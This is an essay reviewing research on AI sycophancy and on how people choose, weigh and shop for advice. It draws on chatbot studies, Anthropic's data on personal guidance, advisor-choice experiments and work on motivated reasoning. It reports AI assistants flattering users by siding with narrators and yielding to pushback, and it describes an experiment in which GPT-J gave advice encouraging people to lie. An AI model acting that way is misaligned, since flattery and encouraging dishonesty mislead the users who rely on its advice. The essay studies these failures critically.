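One solution is to give an assistant both sides of the same story. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a test with 1,591 conflicts from the forum that Cheng and colleagues used, each told from two opposing perspectives. The standard assistant found the narrator not at fault both times in 25% of the conflicts, compared with 19% for an "objective" version and 63% for a strongly sycophantic one. Since all three versions received the same stories, these differences come from the assistant. Some of the objective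 version's 19% may come from one-sided storytelling, but that version could still have been somewhat agreeable, and in some conflicts neither person is at fault.

### Arguing with the reply

A user who dislikes a reply can ask again in a new chat or argue in the same one. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked its assistant, Claude, what to do in their own lives. People pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and an average of 15% in other domains. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

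This may mean that pressure makes Claude more likely to agree, but part of the difference could come from the classifier. One of its criteria was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, which Claude could fail only if someone challenged it. People may also push back most in conversations where Claude would have been agreeable anyway.

Pushback can also be reasonable, since the user knows their partner and the assistant has only the user's account. In the health logs, users disagreed or reacted negatively in some other way in only about 2% of conversations, but one disagreement was often followed by another. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest that these users may have been correcting a misunderstanding or trying to make the chatbot agree.

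Anthropic also tested newer models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Both models were given the same user messages, so the wording did not cause the difference. The size of the improvement is less certain, because testing on conversations that earlier models handled badly tends to make a newer model look better than it is.

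### A wish or only a belief

We can learn little from these studies about whether people wanted a particular answer. Leung and Urminsky measured what people believed about caffeine, not what they hoped was true, and a heavy coffee drinker may both believe and hope that caffeine is harmless. In four of their studies, only 5% to 11% of participants said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed, and the results held when those participants were excluded. People may not notice or admit such a motive, but this is still some evidence against the idea that most slanted questions are deliberate attempts to get approval. Urminsky expects people to have quite different goals on hot-button political issues.

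Pushback more strongly suggests that the user wants a particular answer, because they have already received an answer and aren't satisfied with it. But a woman who argues with advice to stay in her job may sincerely believe the advice is wrong.

A better test would look at people whose hopes and beliefs conflict, such as the woman if she doubts she will find another job. She might ask why so few companies are hiring if her belief guides her wording, or which companies are hiring if her hope does. Leung and Urminsky's method could separate the effects of hope and belief if researchers also asked participants what they hoped was true before having them write their search terms.

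## Do people choose advisors who agree, or keep asking until one does?

The woman with the resignation letter could word her question fairly and still get the answer she hopes for by asking a friend who has never liked her employer instead of her father, who worries about money. She could also keep asking AI assistants until one approves. Both are forms of advisor shopping, which means choosing whom to ask, or asking repeatedly, to get the desired answer.

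Shopping for advice can mislead her even if every advisor is honest. Her friend may sincerely think she should leave, while her father sincerely thinks she should stay. If she asks only the friend, or asks both and forgets what her father said, she will overestimate how much she has learned from the friend's opinion.

Someone who prefers an advisor who usually agrees with them isn't necessarily shopping for the answer they want. People often never find out whether advice was right, so they have few ways to judge an advisor. Under some conditions, they can reasonably use agreement to do so.

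### Why agreement can be a sign of accuracy

Suppose that a judge and an advisor answer questions with two options each, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the judge is right with probability p and the advisor with probability a, then

chance of agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) gives the example of a judge who is right 71% of the time. An advisor who is right 80% of the time agrees with this judge in 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.20 = 62.6% of cases, while one who is right 60% of the time agrees in 54.2%. Over enough questions, the judge could therefore work out which advisor is more accurate without seeing the correct answers.

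A judge may need many questions to identify the better advisor by agreement alone. Over 60 questions, the better advisor would agree with the judge about five more times than the worse one, but luck alone typically shifts that difference by about five in either direction. If the judge is only guessing (p = 0.5), the formula gives a 50% agreement rate for every advisor, so the judge can't use agreement to tell which advisor is better.

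Judging advisors by agreement is unreliable when an advisor's answer depends on the judge's. An advisor who copies the judge always agrees and is right 71% of the time, as often as the judge. An independent advisor who is never wrong would agree only 71% of the time. Ranking the two by agreement would put the copier above the perfect advisor.

If a judge is 71% sure of an answer, agreement from an independent advisor who is right 80% of the time should raise that confidence to about 91% (0.568/0.626), but agreement from an advisor who copies the judge's answer should leave it at 71%. Agreement from an agreeable AI assistant should leave it somewhere in between.

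### Nine experiments on choosing an advisor

Agreement seems to influence people when they lack better information. *Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter, describes earlier work by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), who found that when people got no feedback, they were influenced more by advisors who tended to agree with them than by equally accurate advisors who agreed less often.

Jaquiery and Yeung tested whether people also choose such advisors. They ran nine online experiments and analysed data from 360 people. Participants first answered questions with help from two computerised advisors, one at a time. On each later question, they gave their own answer, picked which advisor to hear from, and then gave a final answer.

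In the dots task, participants saw two boxes of dots for 0.3 seconds and judged which contained more. In most versions of the dates task, they judged whether a 20th-century event happened before or after a given year. When the choice was between an agreeing advisor and an accurate one, they placed the event on a timeline instead. In some dates experiments, participants saw the right answers while getting to know the advisors. The table gives the average share of choices that went to the advisor named first.

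| Choice between advisors | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Agreeing or accurate | 46% | 51% | 17% |

The four figures between 45% and 52% are not statistically distinguishable from an even split. People preferred the advisor who agreed with them more often when they received no feedback, but this preference was no longer detectable when they did. Feedback probably weakened the preference, but this is not certain because the difference between 63% and 52% was not statistically significant.

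In the dots experiment, people chose the advisor who agreed with them more often, though that advisor's agreement was weaker evidence that they were right. Both of these advisors were right 71% of the time. The more agreeable one endorsed 84% of participants' correct answers and 61% of their wrong ones, while the less agreeable one endorsed 66% and 17%. When the more agreeable advisor endorsed an answer, a typical participant had a 77% chance of being right, compared with 90% for the less agreeable advisor.

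This made no detectable difference to the accuracy of their final answers on the dots task. On the dates task, their accuracy rose by nine percentage points with the less agreeable advisor and four with the more agreeable one. The less agreeable advisor was also slightly more accurate on that task, which explains part of the gap.

Asking people to choose between an agreeing and an accurate advisor tests more directly whether they use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy. In the dots version, the accurate advisor was right 80% of the time and agreed 62.6% of the time, while the agreeing advisor was right 62.6% of the time and agreed 80% of the time. People who judged by agreement alone should have picked the agreeing advisor. Without feedback, participants showed no overall preference, but individuals differed widely, with some always choosing the accurate advisor and others always choosing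 the agreeing one.

Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that people may become suspicious when an advisor agrees with an answer they were unsure of. An independent advisor should agree with them less often on questions they find hard, but this advisor did not. It is also possible that some people want accuracy and others want agreement, or that people who could not tell the advisors apart settled on one for no particular reason.

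With feedback, people chose the agreeing advisor only 17% of the time, the strongest preference in the series. The difference between the advisors was easy to see, since the accurate one was off by about 4 years on average and the agreeing one by about 16. Still, people mostly gave up agreement when they could see that it made them less accurate.

The woman's situation is closer to the experiments without feedback. But none of the participants had a reason to hope that one box contained more dots, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. They may have preferred advisors who agreed with them because they thought those advisors were accurate, or because they enjoyed being told they were right. Their preference is weak evidence about how someone who badly wants to leave her job would choose an advisor.

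Research on politics and the media comes closer to studying such wishes. Selective exposure is the tendency to seek out information that fits one's views. Jaquiery and Yeung describe the evidence for this tendency as moderate, citing a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, *Feeling validated versus being correct*. The evidence that people avoid sources likely to disagree is poor, and it gets weaker as the tasks become more realistic. If the same applies to advice, the woman may be keen to talk to her sympathetic friend and still be willing to hear from her father.

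### Choosing between AI advisors

Many studies of agreeable AI ask people how much they liked a single chatbot rather than having them choose one. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more inclined to return to a chatbot that had taken their side. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), Braden Hall and William Hart report a similar finding in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots.

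People whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed messages. A popular model with no special instructions had about the same effects as the validating one. Lee takes this as evidence that users' wish for agreement has produced agreeable AI. However, each participant used only one chatbot, so the experiment shows what people like but not which chatbot they would choose if they could compare them.

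In one of five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people described a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then had a short conversation about it with each of three unlabelled AIs. One AI affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming AI, well above the 33% expected by chance. Judging from the reported statistics, the other two got roughly 25% and 20%.

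People who chose the affirming AI tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice. This suggests that people chose the affirming AI more because they wanted to feel understood and talk easily than because they mistook agreement for accuracy.

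The comparison may exaggerate the appeal of agreement itself. Ibrahim and colleagues used a second AI to remove validating or affirming language from the neutral AI's replies, so a participant who wanted to feel understood but didn't mind disagreement had only one obvious choice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the baseline chatbot was already fairly agreeable, and people did not prefer the more sycophantic version.

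Another of the five studies looked at whether people come to prefer agreeable AI to other people. It followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with an affirming, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group had no AI. The suggested topics were possibly unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week, participants in the AI groups rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the AI and from people close to them.

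On average, people still leaned towards friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the affirming AI than with the neutral one. This effect is small (0.19 standard deviations) and reflects what people said they were inclined to do. They didn't spend detectably less time with others. The effect seemed to come mainly from feeling understood, not from feeling more certain about what to do.

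The main evidence that people want to hear a different opinion comes from Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. In one, the user had to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. Someone who had put caring for others above achievement would see these replies:

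- **Same decision, same values:** go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- **Same decision, other values:** go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- **Other decision, same values:** stay at home and work, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

Participants said which advisor they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. In 40% of cases, they chose the advisor that shared their values but recommended the other decision. They chose the advisor that matched both their values and their decision in 31% of cases, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative if it appeals to something they care about.

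This isn't strong evidence against a preference for agreement. Two of the three advisors recommended the decision that participants supposedly favoured, and together they got 60% of the choices, compared with the 67% expected from random picking. More seriously, Park and colleagues inferred this decision from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do. Someone can value caring for others and still think the presentation matters more this time.

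If participants actually favoured the other decision in 40% of cases and always chose an advisor who agreed with them, the dissenting advisor would get 40% of the choices and the other two would get 30% each. Park and colleagues found almost exactly this split, so their result is compatible with people wanting only agreement. Asking participants for their decision before showing them the replies would show whether they were choosing advisors who agreed with them.

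The preference also faded when participants chose advisors for new tasks without seeing the replies first. The share of choices for no AI advisor ranged from 12% when the AI would only give advice to 38% when it would act for them.

### What a yes is worth after several attempts

Even if the woman does not know in advance which advisor will agree with her, she can still get agreement if she keeps asking. Suppose that each advisor says yes to 70% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, that their replies are independent, and that she starts out thinking her plan is equally likely to be good or bad.

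If she asks one advisor and gets a yes, she should become 70% confident that the plan is good, since 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3) = 0.7. Her confidence should rise less if she asks five advisors and remembers only that at least one said yes. A good plan gets at least one yes with probability 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, and a bad plan does with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83.2%. Her confidence should therefore be 0.998/(0.998 + 0.832), or about 55%. Almost any plan gets a yes if she asks enough people, so that yes is very weak evidence that the plan is good.

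If she remembers that the first four advisors said no, her plan looks much worse. Each no multiplies the odds that the plan is good by 3/7, and the final yes multiplies them by 7/3. Starting from even odds, she ends at (3/7)³, or about 0.08 to 1, which is a confidence of 7%.

| Advisors asked | Chance that a bad plan gets at least one yes | Confidence if she knows only that somebody said yes | Confidence if everyone but the last said no |
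|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 51% | 64% | 50% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 55% | 7% |
| 10 | 97% | 51% | 0.1% |

Asking until an advisor agrees is harmful when she treats the last reply as if it were the only one. She then feels 70% confident whether she asked one advisor or ten. If she resigns at the first yes and is willing to ask up to five times, she will go ahead with 83% of bad plans, compared with 30% if she asks only once.

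The calculation also shows that asking several advisors is not a fault in itself. If she counts every reply, she learns more from five advisors than from one, even though she stopped at the first yes. Her reason for stopping matters only if it leads her to forget some of the replies.

It also isn't suspicious that she asks again after a no but not after a yes. If she starts out 70% confident that she should leave, a yes raises her confidence to 84%, which may be enough to act on. A no lowers it to 50%, and anyone would then want another opinion. An unbiased person who leans towards an answer will therefore stop sooner when advisors agree, and an observer could easily think that person was shopping for agreement.

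### Several AIs, or the same AI several times

The figures above assume that the advisors' replies are independent, which is rarely true of AI assistants. If one assistant gives the same answer about her plan however often she asks, four noes from it count as one. A yes from a different, independent assistant should then bring her confidence back to 50%, not 7%. Similarly, five independent yeses would make her 99% confident, but five from an assistant that always repeats its answer should leave her at 70%.

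An assistant may change its answer by chance or because she has reworded her question. If she has reworded it, a yes may reflect the wording more than the facts about her job. Even a new chat may not give her a fresh opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that AI systems increasingly store users' preferences and past decisions across conversations, so the assistant may already have information about the answer she wants.

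Different AIs can also make the same errors, and people may not allow for this. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AIs to help them predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Participants answered, read the AIs' predictions and explanations one after another, and answered again.

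On two of the three tasks, people who saw advice from three AIs gave more accurate final answers than people who saw advice from one. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. Five AIs did not improve accuracy further. Whether the AIs agreed with each other mattered more than how many there were. The table covers the groups that saw three AIs.

| Task | Switched when all three AIs disagreed with them | Switched when two of the three did | Kept a correct answer against three wrong AIs | Kept a correct answer against two wrong AIs |
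|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A single AI that agreed with the participant roughly halved the rate of switching. Switching when a panel unanimously disagrees could be sensible, although Tsuchiya and Baba describe it as overreliance. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time. If three independent AIs all disagree with someone who has that record, that person has only a 12% chance of being right and should switch.

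However, the three AIs were simple models that Tsuchiya and Baba had trained on the same 500 cases, so they were not independent. If all three always gave the same answer, the participant's chance of being right would be 43%, and switching would hardly help. The true figure lies between 43% and the figure for independent AIs, and participants had no good way to work it out. Someone who puts the same question to three commercial assistants has the same problem.

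Tsuchiya and Baba assigned the panels and showed participants every reply, so they weren't studying advisor shopping. But they found that one dissenting AI was often enough to stop people from abandoning a correct answer, which suggests that people who discard replies they dislike lose the protection that dissent can provide.

### Whether people actually shop

The experiments with AI advisors described here show which AI people like, or which they would pick from a small set. None both let people keep asking until they were satisfied and recorded when they stopped. The best evidence that shopping for an advisor who agrees works comes from a different field, where the shoppers clearly want a particular answer.

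A company wants its auditor to approve its accounts without reservations, and it can replace an auditor who won't. In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, Lennox (2000) estimated what reports British companies would have received if they had made the opposite decision about keeping their auditor. Comparing reports before and after a switch wouldn't show whether switching helped, because a company in trouble may get a bad report from any auditor. Lennox concluded that the companies would have received unfavourable reports more often, so their choices seem to have got them better opinions.

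This comparison counts companies that keep a lenient auditor as well as those that drop a strict one. Likewise, the woman could be shopping for agreement if she always goes back to an assistant that takes her side, even if she never asks another. The estimates depend on how well a statistical model can predict a report that no auditor wrote. Companies also have more to gain than she does, because investors and lenders read the report, while she mainly has to convince herself.

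With AI, people may be more likely to ask too few advisors than too many. The blog snurb.info describes a study in which people questioned ChatGPT about nuclear power. More than half of their prompts were neutral, because they expected the chatbot to confirm their attitudes and wanted to avoid that. Half of the participants asked it for more sources but barely skimmed them, and only a few checked its answers against sources they found elsewhere.

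An agreeable reply may also lead people to stop seeking advice sooner. In another of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an affirming or a neutral AI, then thought about raising it with someone they would normally confide in. After talking to the affirming AI, people felt more strongly that they had already discussed the situation enough (by 0.26 standard deviations), and they expected it to take slightly more effort to make the other person understand. If the assistant approves of the woman's plan the first time she asks, she may never call her father.

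To test whether people shop for agreement, researchers could give them a series of independent advisors whose answers had been randomly set in advance. Participants would say which answer they wanted and how likely they thought it was, then rate their confidence in it after each reply. The stopping point alone would not show shopping, because a reasonable person who already leans toward an answer also stops sooner after an advisor agrees. Researchers would learn more from how far participants' confidence fell after each disagreement, and whether they still took those disagreements into account once an advisor agreed.

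## Do people give more weight to advice they want to hear?

Suppose the woman with the resignation letter asks her friend, who tells her to leave, and her father, who tells her to stay. If she gives more weight to her friend's advice, it may be because she wants to leave, or because that advice is closer to what she already thinks. People treat advice differently depending on how far it is from their own opinion, even when they have no reason to prefer any answer. So we need to know the effect of that distance before asking what further effect comes from wanting a particular answer.

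### How weight changes with distance

Yaniv ran two further experiments on historical dates in which he varied how far the advice was from the judge's first estimate. In one, 48 judges saw other students' real estimates, which were on average 24, 50 or 94 years from the judge's own. In the other, the computer generated advice for 76 judges by adding or subtracting roughly 18, 43 or 72 years. The table shows the mean weight of advice for the more accurate and less accurate halves of each group.

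| Advice and judges | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real advice, more accurate judges | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real advice, less accurate judges | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Computed advice, more accurate judges | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computed advice, less accurate judges | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

In both experiments, judges who knew more gave less weight to advice that was far from their own answers. Judges who knew less showed no clear pattern with real advice, perhaps because they felt that even a distant answer could help them.

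Yaniv tested only three distances between advice and initial estimate, so the results couldn't show what happens when the two are very close. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, used a finer scale in six experiments. In the first, 27 students estimated distances between European capitals and received advice that differed from their estimates by 5% to 75%. Near advice got little weight too. On the fitted curve, the weight was about 0.14 when the advice was 5% away and 0.3 when it was 20% away, and it declined slowly at the largest distances. When the advice was nearest, the students left their estimate unchanged about 80% of the time. A difference that small, such as 1,050 kilometres against a guess of 1,000, gives little reason to change the estimate.

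Distant advice can move an estimate further than close advice even when it gets less weight. A judge who goes 30% of the way towards advice 20 units away moves 6 units, while one who goes 20% of the way towards advice 60 units away moves 12. Schultze and colleagues found that estimates moved further the more distant the advice was.

Doctors showed the same pattern in Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*. 157 British general practitioners estimated the chance that each of 20 imaginary patients had bowel cancer, before and after seeing the estimate of a real risk calculator. Each extra percentage point of disagreement moved the doctor's estimate by 0.78 points when the two estimates were close, and by about 0.58 points when they were 50 points apart. The mean weight given to the calculator's estimate was 0.54, which is high for this kind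 of experiment, although doctors ignored the calculator in 29% of cases and adopted its figure in 27%. In an earlier interview study, experienced doctors had said they ignored such calculators when they disagreed with them.

### When it is reasonable to discount distant advice

If an advisor's answer is very far from yours, at least one of you is badly wrong. Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010), in *Why do people give less weight to advice the further it is*, show that a rational person who knows more about her own competence than about the advisor's will often conclude that the advisor is the one who is wrong.

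Suppose a judge knows that her estimates are typically off by 20 years. She thinks her advisor is equally likely to be reliable (also typically off by 20 years) or unreliable (typically off by 80). Under the earlier formula, the best weight is 0.5 for a reliable advisor and about 0.06 for an unreliable one. If the advice is 10 years from her own estimate, there is a 73% chance that the advisor is reliable (assuming that errors follow a normal distribution), so the best weight is 0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.06, or about 0.38. If the advice is 100 years away, that chance falls to about 1% and the best weight to about 0.06.

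The woman with the letter may therefore be right to give her father's advice less weight if she knows her job well and has little idea how well he understands it. If she is as unsure of her own judgement as of his, the size of their disagreement gives her no reason to favour her own.

### Agreement raises confidence

Advice can make people more confident even when they don't change their answer. In the first experiment by Schultze and colleagues, the advice closest to students' own estimates raised their confidence by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, even though most of them kept their estimate. Advice more than about 35% to 40% away from their estimate produced no detectable gain. The doctors in the cancer study gave a range around each estimate, and on average this range narrowed from 18.5 to 16 percentage points after they saw the calculator's figure. It narrowed more when that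 figure was close to their own estimate.

*The Bad Thing About Good Advice* distinguishes a person's best guess from the probabilities they assign to all the possible answers. When a good advisor largely agrees with someone, the person's best guess hardly moves, but the person may become much surer that other answers are wrong. The weight of advice misses this effect because it measures only movement in the best guess.

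That is reasonable if the advisor reached the answer independently. In the experiment by Schultze and colleagues, students believed they were seeing the estimates of a high-ranking earlier participant, but the computer had calculated each one from the student's own estimate, so an answer 5% away was no evidence that the student was right. Yaniv's two experiments suggest that such advice improves accuracy very little. Real estimates from other students cut the average error from 50 years to 40, while computed ones cut it only from 66 to 63.

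### Good news about oneself

Yaniv thought motives were unlikely to explain why his students discounted advice, because they answered in private, earned money for accuracy, and didn't have to justify their answers or save face. But the woman with the letter may have to explain her decision to her family, and she may dislike admitting that she misjudged her job.

In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) gave people objective feedback about their intelligence and beauty. When the news was good, people revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. When it was bad, they gave too little weight to the strength of the evidence, revised their beliefs less predictably, and became averse to learning more. In a neutral control task, the direction of the news made no difference.

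In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) asked people how likely it was that they had scored in the top half on an intelligence test. People changed their estimates too little after any feedback, but more after good feedback than bad. Both biases were much weaker when some of the same people judged a robot's performance instead of their own.

Other researchers have not found this asymmetry. In *Good news and bad news are still news*, Coutts (2018) had 326 people judge the probability of four events. Two depended on rolls of virtual dice, one on historical temperatures, and one on how well the participant had done on a quiz compared with others. After stating a probability, participants received three signals about whether the event had happened, each with a two-thirds chance of being true. Coutts randomly chose which participants would win $80 if a given event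 had occurred, so the same roll of the dice was good news for some people and didn't matter to others.

Participants gave more weight to signals that an event had *not* happened, whether or not they had a reason to care. Their updating was about as lopsided when they judged dice as when they judged their own quiz result, and less lopsided when they judged someone else's. Coutts points out that a narrower experiment, comparing only the two quiz judgments, could have made the lopsidedness look like hurt pride. This is a reason for caution about experiments with a single neutral comparison, such as the robot.

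The other evidence is mixed. According to Coutts, Ertac (2011) found that people gave more weight to bad news about their performance, and Barron (2016) found no preference for good news when people stood to gain £10. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) concludes that good news alone isn't enough to produce motivated reasoning. If wishes distort how people use information, they don't do so every time someone wants a particular answer to be true.

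In these experiments, researchers gave the feedback, not an advisor. Oprea and Yuksel (2022) came closer to advice in *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs* by letting people exchange beliefs about how well they had done on an intelligence test. These beliefs were already biased and became more so after the exchange, because people treated a peer's belief as more informative when it was flattering. If the woman does the same, she may conclude that her friend understands the situation better than her father does simply because she prefers what the friend says.

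### Hoping for one result and expecting another

Most of these experiments gave participants news about themselves. People tend to believe flattering things about themselves, so what participants hoped usually matched what they believed. *The Heart Trumps the Head* (Tappin, van der Leer and McKay, 2017) separated the two by using the 2016 US presidential election, in which many people wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to.

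Researchers recruited 900 Americans before the 2016 presidential election and analysed data from 811. About half expected their preferred candidate to win, and the rest expected that candidate to lose. Most of the second group (314 of 405) wanted Donald Trump to win but expected Hillary Clinton to. Everyone marked who they thought would win on a sliding scale from 0 to 100. They then read a passage about national polls, which emphasised either that Clinton was likely to win or that Trump was, and marked the scale again.

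People shifted their expectations further towards the polls when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted, whether the polls confirmed or contradicted what they already expected. There was no sign of ordinary confirmation bias. People shifted further when the polls contradicted their expectations, but this was largely because many were already close to certain and had little room to move when the polls agreed with them.

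Tappin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the 370 people who were less sure at the start. These people moved a median of 3.1 points towards welcome polls and 0.7 towards unwelcome ones. Movement was almost the same whether the polls matched their expectations (1.8 points) or not (2.0 points). The difference between welcome and unwelcome polls is small in absolute terms, but it fits desirability bias rather than confirmation bias.

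Tappin and colleagues could not randomly assign which candidate people wanted to win. Trump's supporters may have sincerely believed that polls underestimated him, which would have given them a reason to take a poll in his favour more seriously than one against him, even if they didn't care who won. Coutts did randomly assign what people wanted to be true, and found no effect.

The results may differ because Coutts told people exactly how reliable each signal was, while readers of a poll have to judge that for themselves. People may give more weight to welcome advice mainly because wanting to hear it makes the source seem more reliable. This can't fully explain the difference, because Mobius and colleagues also used signals of known reliability. But the woman's situation is more like the election than the dice, since nobody can tell her how often her friend, her father or an AI assistant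 is right about such things.

### Advice that permits a profitable lie

People welcome some advice because it permits them to do something that benefits them. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, where 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. Higher reports paid more, up to £3 for a six, and a randomly chosen tenth of the participants received the money. Honest reports would average 3.5.

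Most participants first read a short piece of advice encouraging them either to be honest or to report a high number whatever they rolled. Some of the advice came from people and some from GPT-J, an open-source language model that Leib and colleagues had trained on the human-written advice. The table shows the results for participants who didn't know whether a person or GPT-J had written their advice.

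| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 21% |
| AI, for honesty | 4.00 | 22% |
| Person, for honesty | 3.92 | 19% |
| AI, for dishonesty | 4.59 | 32% |
| Person, for dishonesty | 4.58 | 39% |

Advice to lie raised the average report by about 0.6, whether it came from a person or an AI, while advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Telling participants whether a person or an AI had written the advice also made no detectable difference. People appear to have followed the advice they wanted and ignored the rest.

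However, advice to lie had more room to change the average than advice to be honest. People who got no advice reported 3.98 on average, so advice to lie could raise that by up to 2.02, while advice to be honest could lower it by only 0.48 before everyone was honest. The AI's advice to lie produced 30% of the possible increase. Equally effective advice to be honest would have lowered the average by 0.14. The experiment can't rule out an effect of that size, because the margin of error for the honesty advice runs from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.31.

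People may also have learned more from the advice to lie than from the advice to be honest. Most people already know they should be honest, but they may not know how others see a small lie in an online study. Among participants who knew the source of the advice, those advised to lie rated over-reporting as more common (76 out of 100, compared with 67 for those advised to be honest) and easier to justify (41 compared with 28). Participants gave these ratings after the die roll, so some may have been excusing what they had just done.

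Leib and colleagues didn't ask participants beforehand whether they hoped for permission to lie. Everyone had a financial reason to want it, but participants who had no intention of lying would have read the same text as those looking for an excuse. An experiment could compare these two groups by recording what people planned to report before they read the advice.

### AI advice that matches an opinion

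Several experiments with algorithms and AI test how people respond to advice that fits what they already think, but give them no reason to want that advice. In *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that 904 participants in the Netherlands were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The pattern did not appear in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this was because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made Dutch officials more alert to the danger.

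Someone can hold a stereotype without wishing it were true, so this is evidence about belief rather than desire. The same applies to an experiment by Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis of an imaginary patient and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants trusted the recommendation more and accepted it more often when it matched their diagnosis. But a psychologist who ignores the AI will still "accept" every recommendation that matches her own view. The trust ratings are more informative, although someone with relevant training can reasonably trust an advisor more for agreeing with them.

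In an experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, 81 people diagnosed patients from short descriptions. Participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a recommendation in an AI voice, and then chose and rated again. The recommendation matched their first choice half the time. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the recommendation differed from it and in 1.2% when it matched. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points after a matching recommendation and fell by only 0.09 after a differing one. A humanlike voice had about the same effect as a robotic one.

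Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see the lopsided change in confidence as a sign of confirmation bias. They argue that an even-handed person's confidence would fall after disagreement about as much as it rises after agreement. This would be true if everyone kept their first diagnosis, but many people switched, so their second confidence rating was for a different diagnosis.

Suppose someone choosing among three diagnoses gives her first choice a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. The AI is right 70% of the time, and when it is wrong it is equally likely to name either wrong option. If it agrees with her, Bayes' rule raises her confidence by 32 points, to 82% (0.35/0.425). If it names another diagnosis, her first choice falls to 26% and the AI's rises to 61%. She should then switch, and she will be 11 points more confident in her new choice than she was in her original one. So even someone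 with no bias can gain much more confidence from agreement than from disagreement, without losing confidence in either case.

The participants who switched behaved much like this, and were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than in the old one. Those who kept their diagnosis after the AI disagreed became 0.36 points less confident in it. That drop could be too small, but it depends on how reliable they thought the AI was, and people who thought it reliable were probably more likely to switch.

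The participants had no reason to hope that an invented patient had one illness rather than another. Someone who finds a lump and hopes it is harmless might respond quite differently when an AI tells her it is.

### Raising the price of being wrong

Suppose a woman discounts her father's advice. If she does so because it is unpleasant to hear, she should take it more seriously when a mistake would hurt her more. If she sincerely thinks he gives bad advice, higher stakes shouldn't make her trust him more. Zhang and Rand (2023) used this reasoning in *Sincere or motivated?* to study why people discount advice from supporters of another political party.

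In one study, 3,206 American Democrats and Republicans rated the accuracy of ten headlines on non-political subjects, such as the keto diet, from 1 to 7. They then saw the rating of an advisor, who was either a Joe Biden or a Donald Trump voter, and rated the headline again. The advisor's rating always matched the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, so participants did best by adopting it. Some participants could earn up to one cent for their second rating, and the others could earn up to $10.

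With one cent at stake, Democrats moved 69% less towards a Republican's rating than towards an identical one from a Democrat. Republicans showed no detectable bias. Zhang and Rand had expected a $10 reward to reduce the Democrats' bias, but found no significant reduction. They conclude that the Democrats sincerely thought Republicans were worse at the task.

On its own, this result is weaker evidence than it seems. A rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that the larger reward could have cut the Democrats' bias by more than half without the experiment detecting it. The $10 reward also may not have been enough to outweigh a strong dislike of agreeing with the other party.

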